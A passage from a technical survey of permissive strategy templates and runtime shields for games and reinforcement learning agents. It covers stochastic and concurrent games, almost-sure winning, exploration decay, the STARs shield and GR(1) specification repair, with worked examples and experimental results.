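PeSTel timed out on one game when the objectives were given all at once and on two when they were given one at a time, but it never returned too small a winning region. That is good evidence that examples like the one with the loop at a are rare among such games, though it is weaker than the number of games suggests. In some of the games, the controller cannot win from any vertex, so a correct algorithm has nothing to miss. Random objectives may also conflict in different ways from those an engineer would add on purpose.

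Templates also help when a motor or valve fails and some of the controller's edges disappear. Suppose the controller keeps visiting c or d by moving from a to d and back. If a→d becomes unavailable, the controller can use a→c instead, because both edges are in the live group {a→c, a→d}. In general, one marks the missing edges as unsafe and checks for conflicts. If there are any, one solves the smaller game from scratch, so this method misses no solution. If every missing edge keeps becoming available again while the token is at its source, it is enough that each of the controller's vertices has an edge that is not unsafe, co-live or faulty.

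Most of the more than 200 games tested had no conflict even when a random 30% of the edges were faulty, and the conflicts that did occur affected few vertices. Anand and colleagues suggest giving the actuators at those vertices extra maintenance or backup hardware. They later also used templates as run-time shields.

### Games with chance

Phalakarn and colleagues extend templates to stochastic games, in which the controller must win almost surely. The three kinds of condition stay the same. For a Büchi objective, the construction changes only in the step that adds vertices where the controller does not choose the move. This step now adds a vertex where chance decides if all its successors lie in the winning region and at least one brings the token closer to the target. If the token keeps returning to such a vertex, it will almost surely move closer to the target infinitely often.

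For parity objectives, the algorithm uses an older reduction that replaces each chance vertex with a small group of vertices owned by the two players. At the end of each group, either the environment picks the successor and the play records an even priority, or the controller picks it and the play records an odd one. The controller can therefore choose a favorable outcome, but doing so records an odd priority, so it cannot win by relying on such choices alone. The algorithm computes a template for the enlarged game and then deletes all conditions on edges inside the added groups.

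### Games with simultaneous moves

*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) treats games in which both players choose an action at the same time. In its example, two robots move clockwise or anticlockwise through four cells, and the controlled robot has to enter a green cell alone. The other robot can always spoil the attempt if the controlled robot picks its direction by a fixed rule, but a controlled robot that picks at random succeeds almost surely.

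A template for such a game has to restrict probabilities. An unsafe action must have probability 0. For a co-live action, the probabilities at successive visits to a state must have a finite sum, as in the repaired rule for the game with x and y. In a live group, which actions make progress depends on the environment's simultaneous action, so the template records, for each environment action, the set of controller actions that would make progress against it. If the play keeps visiting the group's states, the probabilities of the least likely set at each visit must have an infinite sum.

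Positive probabilities are not enough to ensure progress. The robot that goes with probability 1/2ⁿ on its nth visit to w has a positive chance of never making progress. If the probability is 1/(n + 1) instead, the robot almost surely makes progress, because the chance of no progress in the first N visits is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1), which tends to zero.

The safety templates are maximally permissive, but the Büchi and co-Büchi templates are not. In the co-Büchi example, the controller has four actions a, b, x and y at one state, and the environment has d, e and f. Progress requires a or y against d, b against e, and x against f. The template therefore requires x to keep a substantial probability. But a controller that chooses only between a and b, with equal probability, also wins. It makes no progress against f, but a co-Büchi objective is also met if the token stays among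 the good states.

The paper's Büchi example does not work as stated. Its goal is a state C, and the strategy that is supposed to win without following the template tries to reach C only from a state B, with probability 1/2ⁿ at the nth visit. An environment that always picks the right action can then keep the controller away from C forever with probability about 0.29. It is still true that a strategy can win without following the template. Turn-based games are a special case of games with simultaneous moves, and the strategy that can produce the play a, b, d, a, b, d, … wins without ever giving a→d a positive probability along that play.

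Templates can be combined as before if they do not conflict. In four test games with 26 to 55 states, Anand, Baier and colleagues added random objectives to an existing template, with 100 samples for each setting. One additional Büchi objective conflicted with a Büchi template in at most 36% of cases, and conflicts were more common with co-Büchi objectives and with more objectives at once. Computing the templates is harder than in turn-based games. On 171 games converted from the synthesis competition, the new tool was often orders of magnitude slower than PeSTel, partly because it is written in Python rather than C++.

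The freedom in a template can be useful even with a single objective. In the two-robot example, a controlled robot that picks each direction with probability 1/2 needs about three steps to get into a green cell alone. If the other robot favours one direction, the controlled robot can learn this from the other's moves and adjust its own probabilities. In 10,000 simulated runs for each setting, this noticeably reduced the number of steps against some opponents without the robot having to leave the template.

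## Choosing actions at random inside the winning region

Suppose the robot in the wait-or-go game tosses a fair coin at every visit to w and goes on heads. The robot may wait any number of times, but the probability of n waits in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so it makes infinitely many deliveries with probability 1. The play in which it waits forever remains possible, as the closure property requires, but has probability 0. A designer who accepts probability 1 instead of certainty can therefore allow every finite delay without a deadline, a counter or a template.

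In a random environment this gives up little, because a motor or door that works only some of the time already rules out certainty. Random choice can also replace memory. If the controller can move from s to either l or r and must visit both infinitely often, a deterministic strategy has to remember where it went last. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that in a game of this kind, a memoryless controller wins with probability 1 if it gives both moves a positive probability.

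### The almost-sure winning region

For an MDP with a Büchi objective, the almost-sure winning region W is the set of states from which some policy visits the target infinitely often with probability 1. The classical algorithm, restated by van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, starts with all states and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

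1. Delete every action that could lead outside the set of remaining states.
2. Delete every state from which no path of remaining actions leads to a target state that still has an action.

The states left at the end form W. The remaining actions, called allowed actions here, are those that keep every possible next state inside W.

For example, suppose the robot that moves between a dock, a hall and a crossing starts in the hall, and its target is the dock. At the crossing, chance now decides whether it stays, returns to the hall or reaches the dock. The hall also leads to a ramp, from which the robot slides to the dock with probability 0.999 and otherwise falls into a pit it can never leave.

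| Round | Actions deleted | States deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the pit, which has no path to the dock |
| 2 | sliding down the ramp, which could end in the pit | the ramp, which has no action left |
| 3 | going from the hall to the ramp | none |

The region consists of the dock, the hall and the crossing. From the hall, the robot may go to the dock or the crossing. An opponent could hold the robot at the crossing forever, but if what happens there is random, the robot almost surely leaves eventually.

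The algorithm never deletes a state from which some policy wins almost surely. Such a policy cannot risk entering a state from which no policy wins almost surely, so step 1 keeps all its actions. Some path of these actions reaches the target, so step 2 keeps the state. Blocking the other actions rules out no policy that wins almost surely, because a policy that takes one of them with positive probability may leave W, and then it can no longer win with probability 1. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) uses this argument for agents that cannot observe the state directly.

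Van der Vegt and colleagues note that the sizes of the probabilities do not matter. The robot must avoid the ramp whether the probability of falling is 0.001 or 0.5, since any positive probability of falling rules out almost-sure winning. The designer therefore needs to know only which transitions are possible. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011) gives an algorithm that takes time of order K·m, where m is the number of edges and K is the number of states in the largest part of the graph whose states can all reach one another.

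Van der Vegt and colleagues analyse an MDP made of connected parts, such as the rooms of a building, without constructing the whole model. For each part, they record which sets of exits a policy can make reachable without risking a loss inside that part, and whether it may visit a target on the way. The number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of exits. A second algorithm avoids listing them all and runs in polynomial time. It starts with a policy that reaches as many entrances as possible, then repeatedly removes entrances from which the policy cannot avoid losing.

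The two deletion steps closely resemble the algorithm for the greatest nonblocking supervisor, with chance in place of uncontrollable events. A nonblocking supervisor relies on the plant to complete the task, whereas here the controller's random choices ensure progress.

### A minimum probability for every allowed action

**Fix a number p > 0. A policy that starts in W, takes only allowed actions and gives each of them probability at least p at every step visits the target infinitely often with probability 1.**

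To prove this, let q be the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP and |W| the number of states in W. From every state in W, some path of allowed actions reaches a target state in at least one and at most |W| steps. If the current state is a target, the path takes one step and then follows a shortest route back to the target, which visits no state twice.

At each step of this path, the policy picks the right action with probability at least p, and chance then picks the right next state with probability at least q. Whatever has happened before, the policy therefore visits the target within the next |W| steps with probability at least

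ε = (pq)^|W|.

The probability that a run misses the target in k successive blocks of |W| steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. So for any given step, the probability that the run never visits the target after it is 0. A run with only finitely many visits must have such a step, and summing these zero probabilities over all steps shows that such runs have probability 0.

The policy may depend on the whole history, on rewards or on what the agent has learned, as long as it gives each allowed action at least probability p. With p = 0.05 and two allowed actions, an agent can take the one it prefers 95% of the time.

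The minimum is easier to check than the fairness that Carr and colleagues require, because anyone who can see the policy's probabilities can check the minimum at each step, while fairness depends on the entire infinite run.

Random choice also restores a kind of greatest solution. A memoryless policy that gives every allowed action a positive probability wins almost surely, because a finite MDP has a smallest such probability, which can serve as p. This policy can take every action that any almost-surely winning policy might take in W, so it is the most permissive in the sense of which actions remain possible. But many winning policies choose their actions with other probabilities, and a deterministic policy that always heads for the target does not meet the minimum probability p in states where more than one action is allowed.

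### When an opponent makes some of the moves

The proof also works for turn-based Büchi games. Here W is the ordinary winning region, and the controller gives every move that stays in W probability at least p. The controller can force a visit to the target from every vertex in W, so each vertex of W outside the target joins the target's attractor at some numbered step.

If such a vertex belongs to the controller, the controller has a move to a vertex added earlier and takes it with probability at least p. If it belongs to the environment, every move leads to a vertex added earlier. After leaving a target vertex, the token is still in W, so the same argument applies. Whatever the environment does, the probability of visiting the target within |W| moves is therefore at least p^|W|, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

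In the earlier version of the robot game, the environment sends the robot from the crossing to either the hall or the dock. Suppose the robot goes from the hall to the dock with probability 1/10 and to the crossing otherwise, and the environment always returns it to the hall. The robot then visits the hall ten times on average before it goes to the dock. Nine of those visits lead to a two-move detour through the crossing, and the last is followed by one move to the dock, so the average is 19 moves.

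Chance vertices add the factor q again, and the same construction works in stochastic games with an opponent. It also works when both players move at once. For such games, Anand and colleagues obtain a memoryless winning strategy by removing the actions that a template rules out and giving every remaining action positive probability.

The environment may know the controller's probabilities and past choices, but not its future random choices. Suppose the environment can send the robot to either of two halls, one with the dock on the left and the other with the dock on the right. If it could foresee which way the robot would turn, it would always choose the hall where that turn is wrong. A controller that uses a predictable random number generator therefore has no guarantee against an opponent who has worked out the sequence.

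### Exploration that fades too quickly

The minimum p must not shrink too fast. Suppose that the robot in the wait-or-go game goes with probability 1/(n + 1)² on its nth visit to w and otherwise waits. Both actions always have positive probability. The probability that it has not gone by the end of its Nth visit is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)…(1 − 1/(N + 1)²) = (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)),

because each factor equals n(n + 2)/(n + 1)² and neighbouring factors cancel. As N grows, this tends to 1/2. The robot therefore has an even chance of never making a single delivery.

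The robot does even worse on the Büchi objective, which it wins with probability 0. The probabilities of going add up to about 0.64, which is the expected number of deliveries in the whole infinite run. Since this number is finite, the robot almost surely makes only finitely many deliveries.

This matters for learning agents because many of them explore less over time. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action it currently considers best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the learning algorithm SARSA needs to try every action in every state infinitely often to be sure of finding the best policy. The usual condition is called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", and the overview's example is an ε that gradually shrinks to zero.

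*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says that ε-greedy exploration meets this condition in small, finite MDPs if ε falls to zero, but doesn't specify how fast. An ε of 2/(n + 1)² also falls to zero, but it gives the losing policy above if the robot treats waiting as the best action and picks its random actions with equal probability. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) makes the agent greedier from one episode to the next and derives a limit on how quickly this may happen if exploration is to continue forever.

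A slower decrease can be enough, as long as the probabilities sum to infinity, like the 1/(n + 1) in the earlier example. But when progress takes several steps, what n counts also matters.

Suppose that the robot must choose "forward" at two successive states to reach the target. If it doesn't, it goes back to the first state, and it also returns there after each visit to the target. If it chooses forward with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t of the run, the probability that it succeeds at steps t and t + 1 is at most

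1/((t + 1)(t + 2)).

These bounds sum to 1/2 over all t ≥ 1. The expected number of times the robot reaches the target in an infinite run is therefore at most 1/2, even though the probabilities 1/(t + 1) have an infinite sum.

The robot wins almost surely if each state has its own n, which counts the visits to that state. It then moves forward from the first state infinitely often, so it visits the second state infinitely often, and there too the probabilities have an infinite sum. With a single clock for all states, the robot visits the second state so rarely that the probability of moving forward there is tiny by the time it returns.

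### No shield allows exactly the winning policies

No shield for the wait-or-go game can both leave every almost-surely winning policy unchanged and block all others, even in the framework of Heck and colleagues, where a shield also receives the probabilities the agent has used so far.

For each n, let πₙ be the policy that

- goes with probability 1/(i + 1)² at the ith visit to w, for i = 1, …, n,
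- goes with probability 1/2 at every later visit.

Every πₙ wins almost surely, because it eventually keeps a constant probability of going. Suppose a shield allows all of them, and let π be the policy that goes with probability 1/(i + 1)² at the i-th visit to w. Any finite history of π contains finitely many visits to w, so it is also a history of πₙ for a large enough n. By history mixing, the shield must then also allow π, which almost surely loses.

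The impossibility proof for multi-strategies also works here, with probabilities in place of moves. The agent can still recover no matter how long it has been reducing its probability of going, so no particular reduction has to be blocked.

A shield that enforces a fixed minimum probability p is correct, but it rejects some winning policies. Every reduction in p, such as from 0.02 to 0.01, makes the shield more permissive, so there is no best p. Letting the minimum depend on the number of visits does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot must go with probability at least aₙ at its nth visit, where the aₙ have an infinite sum. Dividing each aₙ by 1 + a₁ + … + aₙ gives smaller minimums whose sum is still infinite, so the new requirement is strictly more permissive and still guarantees infinitely many deliveries.

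### Objectives that require settling down

Random choice fails for co-Büchi objectives. In the game with vertices x and y, the controller must eventually stay at x forever. Both vertices are in the winning region, so every move is allowed. If the controller leaves x with probability at least p > 0 at each step there, it almost surely leaves infinitely often and loses.

End components explain the difference. An end component of an MDP consists of a set of states and, for each of them, a non-empty set of actions, such that

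- these actions never lead out of the set,
- from every state in the set, a path of these actions leads to every other.

Under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever almost surely form an end component. This is because when a policy takes an action infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action almost surely occurs infinitely often, so no recurring action can lead out of the set of recurring states. Conversely, a policy that uses exactly the actions of an end component, each with a fixed positive probability, almost surely visits every state of the component infinitely often. The 2011 paper on symbolic algorithms uses this fact to show that a closed component containing a target state is winning for a Büchi objective.

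For a parity objective, call an end component good if its smallest priority is even. The game with x and y has two end components:

| States | Actions | Smallest priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | stay | 2 | good |
| x and y | stay, go to y, return to x | 1 | bad |

The good component lies inside the larger, bad one. If the controller chooses at random among all allowed actions, every state in the larger component recurs, including y. To win, the controller must commit to the smaller, good component by giving up the move to y.

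In a Büchi game, a component is good if it contains a target state, so every larger component that includes it is good too. Conditions like this, where visiting more states infinitely often can never turn a win into a loss, are called upward-closed. Visiting both l and r infinitely often is another example. *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (2009) cites a 2004 theorem that memoryless random strategies are enough to win almost surely for all upward-closed conditions, even in games with both chance and an opponent. Co-Büchi objectives are not upward-closed, because visiting one more state infinitely often can turn a win into a loss.

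An algorithm can find the good components of an MDP with a parity objective by taking each even priority k in turn, ignoring all states with smaller priorities and finding the largest end components of what remains. Those that contain a state of priority k are good. The almost-sure winning region consists of the states from which the controller can reach a good component with probability 1. The controller can choose actions at random both on the way to a good component and inside it, but once inside it must stop using the actions that lead out.

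The choice of when to stop can also be random. Suppose a robot has to settle in one of two bays, each with priority 2, and the corridor between them has priority 1. At each visit to a bay, the robot commits to that bay with probability at least p > 0 and otherwise remains free to leave. It almost surely commits eventually, and it can move between the bays any finite number of times before then. The strategy needs one bit of memory to record whether the robot has committed.

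Phalakarn and colleagues mention another rule, which is to delete the co-live edges and choose uniformly among those left. If the robot followed this rule instead, it would commit to a bay at once and could no longer take these detours.

### How long random progress can take

A policy that wins with probability 1 can take a long time to reach its target. If the robot in the wait-or-go game goes with probability 1/100 at each visit to w, an operator must allow 459 visits for a 99% chance of delivery.

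The delay can grow exponentially when progress requires several correct choices in a row. Suppose that the robot has to pass n junctions, each with one correct exit and one that leads back to the start, and that it chooses between them with a fair coin. Let Eₙ be the average number of steps it needs to pass all n. It first has to pass n − 1 junctions, which takes Eₙ₋₁ steps on average, and then takes one more step. With probability 1/2 that step sends it back to the start, so

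Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + Eₙ/2.

This simplifies to Eₙ = 2Eₙ₋₁ + 2. With E₀ = 0, the solution is

Eₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2.

For 20 junctions the average is 2,097,150 steps. At one step a second, that takes more than 24 days, while the direct route takes 20 seconds. Every junction lies in the winning region and the robot chooses fairly at each one, so its policy satisfies the theorem with p = 1/2.

More generally, if the robot chooses the correct exit with probability r, where 0 < r < 1, the average is (1/rⁿ − 1)/(1 − r) steps. If a shield guarantees a probability of only 0.1 for each allowed action, the agent may choose the wrong exit with probability 0.9 every time, so the shield cannot guarantee an average below 111,110 steps for five junctions.

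The designer can help the agent reach the target sooner by giving the actions that lead towards it a higher minimum probability than the others. The algorithm for the winning region identifies these actions, because its second step searches for paths to the target. If the robot takes the correct exit with probability 0.9, it passes 20 junctions in about 72 steps on average. This is still more than three times as long as the direct route, and it leaves a probability of only 0.1 at each junction for other actions the robot might prefer.

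## Shields that force a learning agent to make progress

If a learning agent gets more reward by waiting than by delivering, every delivery a shield forces reduces the agent's reward, and the designer needs to know by how much. A shield that followed one fixed winning strategy would leave the agent nothing to learn, so researchers have designed shields that allow a family of winning strategies. How much reward the agent loses depends on which winning strategies the family omits.

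### Learning inside a permissive strategy

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, separate the specification from the reward. The designer knows the specification in advance, but the agent discovers the reward only by acting. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a winning multi-strategy that is as permissive as possible.
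2. Build its memory into the game and delete every move it blocks.
3. Let the agent learn the strategy with the highest reward in the new game.
4. Translate that strategy back into the original game.

Every play of the new game meets the specification, so the agent can explore freely even before it has learned anything. Wen and colleagues use discounted reward and assume that the environment tries to keep it low. Under the usual convergence conditions, their learning algorithm finds an optimal strategy for the new game.

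That strategy is also optimal among all winning strategies of the original game if the multi-strategy in step 1 is the greatest one, because step 2 then removes no winning strategy. Wen and colleagues state this as a theorem for safety specifications that combine a condition on the start with a rule for every pair of consecutive steps. They also cite Ehlers and Finkbeiner's result that greatest strategies exist exactly for "reactive safety" properties, which reduce to safety once one accounts for what the controller and the environment can do in the game.

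Outside this class there may be no optimal strategy to learn. In a small game by Wen and colleagues, the controller can stay at a vertex s₀ or move to s₁, which it must visit at least once. Each move from s₀ earns 10, and the move from s₁ earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at s₀ forever is worth 100 but violates the specification. Every winning strategy misses at least one reward of 10, so it is worth less than 100, but the controller can get as close to 100 as it likes by leaving later. No winning strategy is optimal, even with infinite memory, because some later departure always earns more. This contradicts Wen and colleagues' conclusion that an optimal winning strategy needs infinite memory.

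### What a tighter limit costs

Wen and colleagues tested the method with two robots that take turns moving on a square grid. The controlled robot must never collide with the other one. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the two are diagonal neighbours, but it does not know the reward rule in advance. Collision avoidance is a safety specification, so learning should find the optimum. On a 4-by-4 grid, the learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for positions from which the robot needs 0, 1, 2 or 3 moves to start collecting the reward. These are the highest values possible with a discount factor of 0.9. On a 10-by-10 grid, computing the greatest strategy took 5 minutes and learning took about 13.

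They then required the controlled robot to keep visiting two opposite corners, provided that the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. In principle this should barely lower the achievable value, since the robot can follow the old optimal strategy for any finite time before it heads for a corner. The learned values were nevertheless lower, because the permissive strategy left out some of the winning strategies that delay the longest.

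In a third experiment, on a 3-by-3 grid, the robot had to keep visiting either of two cells. Wen and colleagues compared a memoryless permissive strategy with strategies that count the robot's moves since its last visit and keep the count below a maximum.

| Strategy | Highest discounted reward learned | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 5.74 | 9.9 s |
| Counter, maximum 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 s |
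| Counter, maximum 6 | 8.87 | 16.0 s |
| Counter, maximum 10 | 9.46 | 41.5 s |
| Counter, maximum 14 | 9.70 | 83.9 s |
| Counter, maximum 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 s |

No strategy can earn a reward above 10. Even the smallest counter raised the reward by 41% without lengthening the learning time. Raising the counter's limit from 14 to 20 added only 0.16 to the reward and more than tripled the learning time. A designer can therefore stop raising the limit when the gain no longer justifies the extra computation.

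Discounting makes the loss look smaller than it would be over a long run. Suppose the robot in the wait-or-go game earns 1 for each wait and nothing for its other moves, and may wait at most 20 times in a row. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can still earn about 97% of the discounted reward for waiting forever. But its average reward per step falls to 20/22, or about 91%, because the average counts later deliveries as much as early ones.

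### Following a trained controller

Some designs take a trained controller as given and change its actions as little as possible. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020) uses a learned expert as a guide to good performance. It constructs a controller that is certain to meet the specification over finite paths and earns a reward for choosing the action the expert would choose. This is easier than finding a controller that is both correct and optimal, but it assumes that following the expert most of the time gives good results.

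*Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games* (Avni, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) penalises the shield for interfering. One score measures how badly the system behaves, such as how unevenly cars queue at a junction, and another measures how often the shield changes the controller's command. A weight between 0 and 1 combines the long-run averages of the two scores, and the shield minimises the result in a game where the controller is the opponent and chance decides how the surroundings respond. Bouyer and colleagues penalise every blocked move, whereas here the interference penalty applies only when the shield overrides a command the controller actually gives.

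Avni and colleagues tested these shields on simulated traffic lights. For most weights on interference, the shield intervened less than 10% of the time. One controller, trained on too little variety, eventually got stuck on one setting of the lights, and traffic in the city froze. With a shield, the lights kept changing. However, shields do not guarantee progress at every weight. In one set-up, the shield stopped intervening altogether once the weight reached about 0.5, and such a shield would not free a stuck controller.

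### STARs: a template that acts on probabilities

*Follow the STARs* describes Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), which guarantee progress for any positive value of their main parameter. Before the agent starts, Anand and colleagues compute a winning strategy template with its unsafe actions, co-live actions and live groups. They need only the graph of possible transitions, not the transition probabilities, the rewards or the agent's policy. The designer can treat random events as chance, to win almost surely, or as an opponent's moves, to win surely.

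At run time the shield keeps two kinds of count. For each co-live action a, n(a) is the number of times the run has used a. For each live group H, n(H) is the number of visits to sources of H since the run last took an action from H. Let μ(a) be the probability the agent gives to action a in the current state. The shield assigns each action a score:

- 0 if a is unsafe,
- μ(a) − γ·n(a) if a is co-live,
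- μ(a) + γ·n(H) if a belongs to the live group H,
- μ(a) otherwise.

The shield replaces negative scores with 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ, rescales again, and draws an action from the resulting distribution. The user can change the enforcement parameter γ > 0 while the agent is running.

In the wait-or-go game, the template is the live group {w→g}. Suppose the agent waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. After n waits in a row, the shield lowers the probability of another wait to 0.9/(1 + γn), and it forbids waiting once this probability falls to the threshold θ = 0.05.

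| γ | Average waits before each delivery | Most waits possible |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 9 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 6.1 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 170 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 17 |

With γ = 0.1, the probability that the robot goes rises from 0.10 at first to 0.18 after one wait, 0.40 after five and 0.55 after ten. The count of waits resets to 0 when the robot goes.

### Why the shielded policy follows the template

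Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy meets all three kinds of condition. Unsafe actions have probability 0. A co-live action reaches probability 0 after at most about 1/γ uses, because μ(a) is never more than 1 and each use subtracts γ from it. In the game with vertices x and y, an agent that leaves x with probability 0.5 can do so at most five times if γ = 0.1. The rule of Phalakarn and colleagues failed in this game because repeatedly halving a weight never brings it to zero.

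For a live group H, suppose the run keeps visiting a source of H without taking any action in H. The count n(H) then grows without limit, and the combined share of the other actions tends to zero. Once each of them is at or below θ, the shield removes them all and the agent has to take an action in H. For templates made only of live groups, this happens by the time the count reaches

K = (1/θ − 1)/γ,

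or 1 if that is larger. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, K is 190. The limit in the table is a little lower because that agent already goes with probability 0.1. The argument works even for an agent that would never go by itself, or whose probability of going fades to zero.

For fixed γ and θ, the shield is therefore stricter than the template. In the wait-or-go game, the template allows every finite delay, but the shield with γ = 0.1 allows only what the strategy S₁₉₀ also allows. A smaller γ allows longer delays, but there is no smallest positive γ, so no setting is the most permissive.

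If the user may change γ, it must stay above some fixed positive number. Otherwise a user could halve γ after every wait, so that γ·n tends to zero and the pressure to go disappears. An agent that always prefers to wait might then never make a delivery, even though γ is positive at every step.

### In what sense interference is minimal

The minimum-interference requirement for safety shields doesn't carry over to liveness, so Anand and colleagues prove two other statements.

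The first concerns finite histories. **For any length l and any ε > 0, γ and θ can be chosen so that the shield lowers the probability of each history of length l that could still lead to a win by at most ε.** In the wait-or-go game, a user could choose γ so small that the robot's first thousand steps look almost the same as they would without the shield. The choice of γ and θ depends on l and ε, so a shield that barely affects the first thousand steps may interfere noticeably over a million.

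The other statement concerns the shield's interference over the whole run. Interference at each step is the distance between the agent's original action probabilities and the shielded ones, possibly weighted by how much a change would matter at that point. If the template contains only live groups, the user can make the expected long-run average interference smaller than any ε > 0. The result cannot cover templates with unsafe or co-live actions, because if an agent uses a forbidden action half the time, a correct shield must change its policy considerably, however small γ is.

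### How much reward the agent keeps

For discounted reward, Anand and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, suitable γ and θ keep the reward within ε of the agent's original reward if the winning region is the whole MDP. They choose a number of steps B after which almost no discounted reward remains, then choose γ so small that the shield hardly changes the first B steps. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the rewards after step 50 add at most about 0.05 to a total of up to 10. If the winning region is smaller, the designer can first use a safety shield to keep the agent inside the region while it learns.

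The corresponding theorem for average reward needs a stronger condition. For a Büchi objective, the shielded policy's average reward can come within any ε > 0 of the original policy's if the winning region is the whole MDP and is strongly connected, meaning that every state can reach every other. The agent can then leave a rewarding area, visit the target and return. If these trips are rare enough, they hardly affect the average.

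Without strong connectivity, requiring an agent to visit a state infinitely often can lower the best average reward it can achieve. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in a hall and nothing after it passes through a one-way door to reach its charger. It could average 1 by staying in the hall, but every policy that visits the charger infinitely often averages 0, because the robot can never return to the hall. Its discounted reward can still be close to the maximum, since it can stay in the hall for a long time before going through the door.

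For parity objectives, the May 2026 version of the paper requires the MDP to be a good end component. Anand and colleagues can then use a template without co-live actions, and the proof for Büchi objectives still applies. If the MDP has several good components with different rewards, a shield built without information about the rewards may steer the agent into the wrong one.

Both reward theorems compare the shielded policy with a policy that already gives every action a positive probability. If a policy is deterministic, Anand and colleagues suggest first adding a small probability to every action, but this can itself lower the average reward substantially. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step in one room and 0 in another, and its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the good room, it averages 1. If it switches rooms with any small probability, the same in both rooms,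 it averages only 1/2, because in the long run it spends half its time in each room. A policy that returns to the good room whenever it leaves would avoid most of this loss.

Another reason for caution about the theorem is that, inside a strongly connected winning region, a memoryless policy that gives every action a positive probability already meets a Büchi objective almost surely. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the shield helps by making the agent reach the target more often, since an unshielded agent may do so extremely rarely.

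They state that, against an adversarial environment, suitable parameters can make every run spend any chosen share of its steps at the target, up to 1/|Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. The wait-or-go game shows that this limit is slightly too high. The game has two states, so the limit would allow the robot to spend half its steps at g. But the shield doesn't change the agent's preference for waiting until the first wait. An agent that prefers waiting with probability 0.9 can therefore wait once before every delivery, whatever γ is, and then spends only a third of its steps at g.

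### Experiments with STARs

In the FactoryBot experiments, Anand and colleagues trained a robot to maximise its average reward on a grid and only afterwards required it to keep visiting a set of green cells. They generated 383 grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells and random walls, and ran the robot for 100,000 steps on each. The rewards were 0.7 to 0.9 side lengths from the green cells in 189 grids, and 0.1 to 0.2 side lengths from them in the other 194.

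Raising γ made the robot visit the green cells more often and lowered its average reward. Both effects were stronger when the cells were far away, because each trip took longer. On a 10-by-10 grid without walls in the way, a round trip takes 14 to 18 steps in the far case and 2 to 4 in the close case. A robot that may spend at most a tenth of its time on these trips can therefore make at most one every 140 to 180 steps in the far case and one every 20 to 40 steps in the close case.

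Anand and colleagues compared STARs with simply making all the robot's actions more random. At a similar average reward, the robot with STARs visited the green cells much more often. The randomised robot wandered around the grid and reached them by accident, and its visits stayed very infrequent even with more randomness. They could not compare STARs with the shields of Avni and colleagues because that tool is not public. Those shields also use a fixed weight and cannot accept a new specification while the system is running.

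In the 2026 version, Anand and colleagues add a larger test in the cooking game Overcooked-AI, where agents had to keep producing soups from additional recipes. They computed shields for models with 68,000 to 2.2 million states, and the shield for the largest model took about an hour to compute. The new version also gives figures for LunarLander, which the earlier version described only briefly. In this test, a simulated spacecraft had learned to land safely anywhere, and the shield had to steer it to a randomly placed pad.

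| Shield | Landings on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield prevented the lander from touching down outside the pad but did not steer it onto the pad. The result for STARs, from 200 simulated landings with a well-chosen γ, is encouraging. The theorems do not cover it, however, because the lander has eight continuous state variables and Anand and colleagues computed the shield on a 60-by-60 grid that records only its position. In this model each engine command moves the lander by one cell, but under the real dynamics it often moves differently.

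### Repairing the specification when an assumption fails

A shield with a correct strategy can still lose its guarantee if the environment behaves in a way the designer ruled out. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that updates the specification while the agent is running. GR(1), or generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a class of specifications of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the controller provides these guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees can both include starting conditions, rules for single steps and events that must recur.

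A monitor checks whether the environment's observed behaviour breaks an assumption. If it does, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they permit the observed behaviour.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the controller can still provide all the guarantees.
3. If it can't, the tool produces a strategy with which the environment would defeat the controller. The learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees, and repeats the step if necessary.
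4. The synthesis tool computes a new shield for the repaired specification.

In one test, a mine pump must run after high water and stay off after methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the repair removes that assumption and requires pumping only after high water without methane. Georgescu and colleagues choose this repair because they consider pumping in methane the greater danger.

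A further requirement is that high water must always eventually clear. This cannot be guaranteed if methane can persist forever, so the requirement needs the assumption that methane always eventually disappears for at least two steps in a row. No monitor can detect a violation of such a liveness assumption, so the system can only warn that the methane has not cleared for a long time.

Each learning agent had trained for 200,000 steps under the original conditions before Georgescu and colleagues tested it under changed ones. They measured success as compliance with the two repaired pumping rules.

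| Controller | Success | Reward |
|---|---|---|
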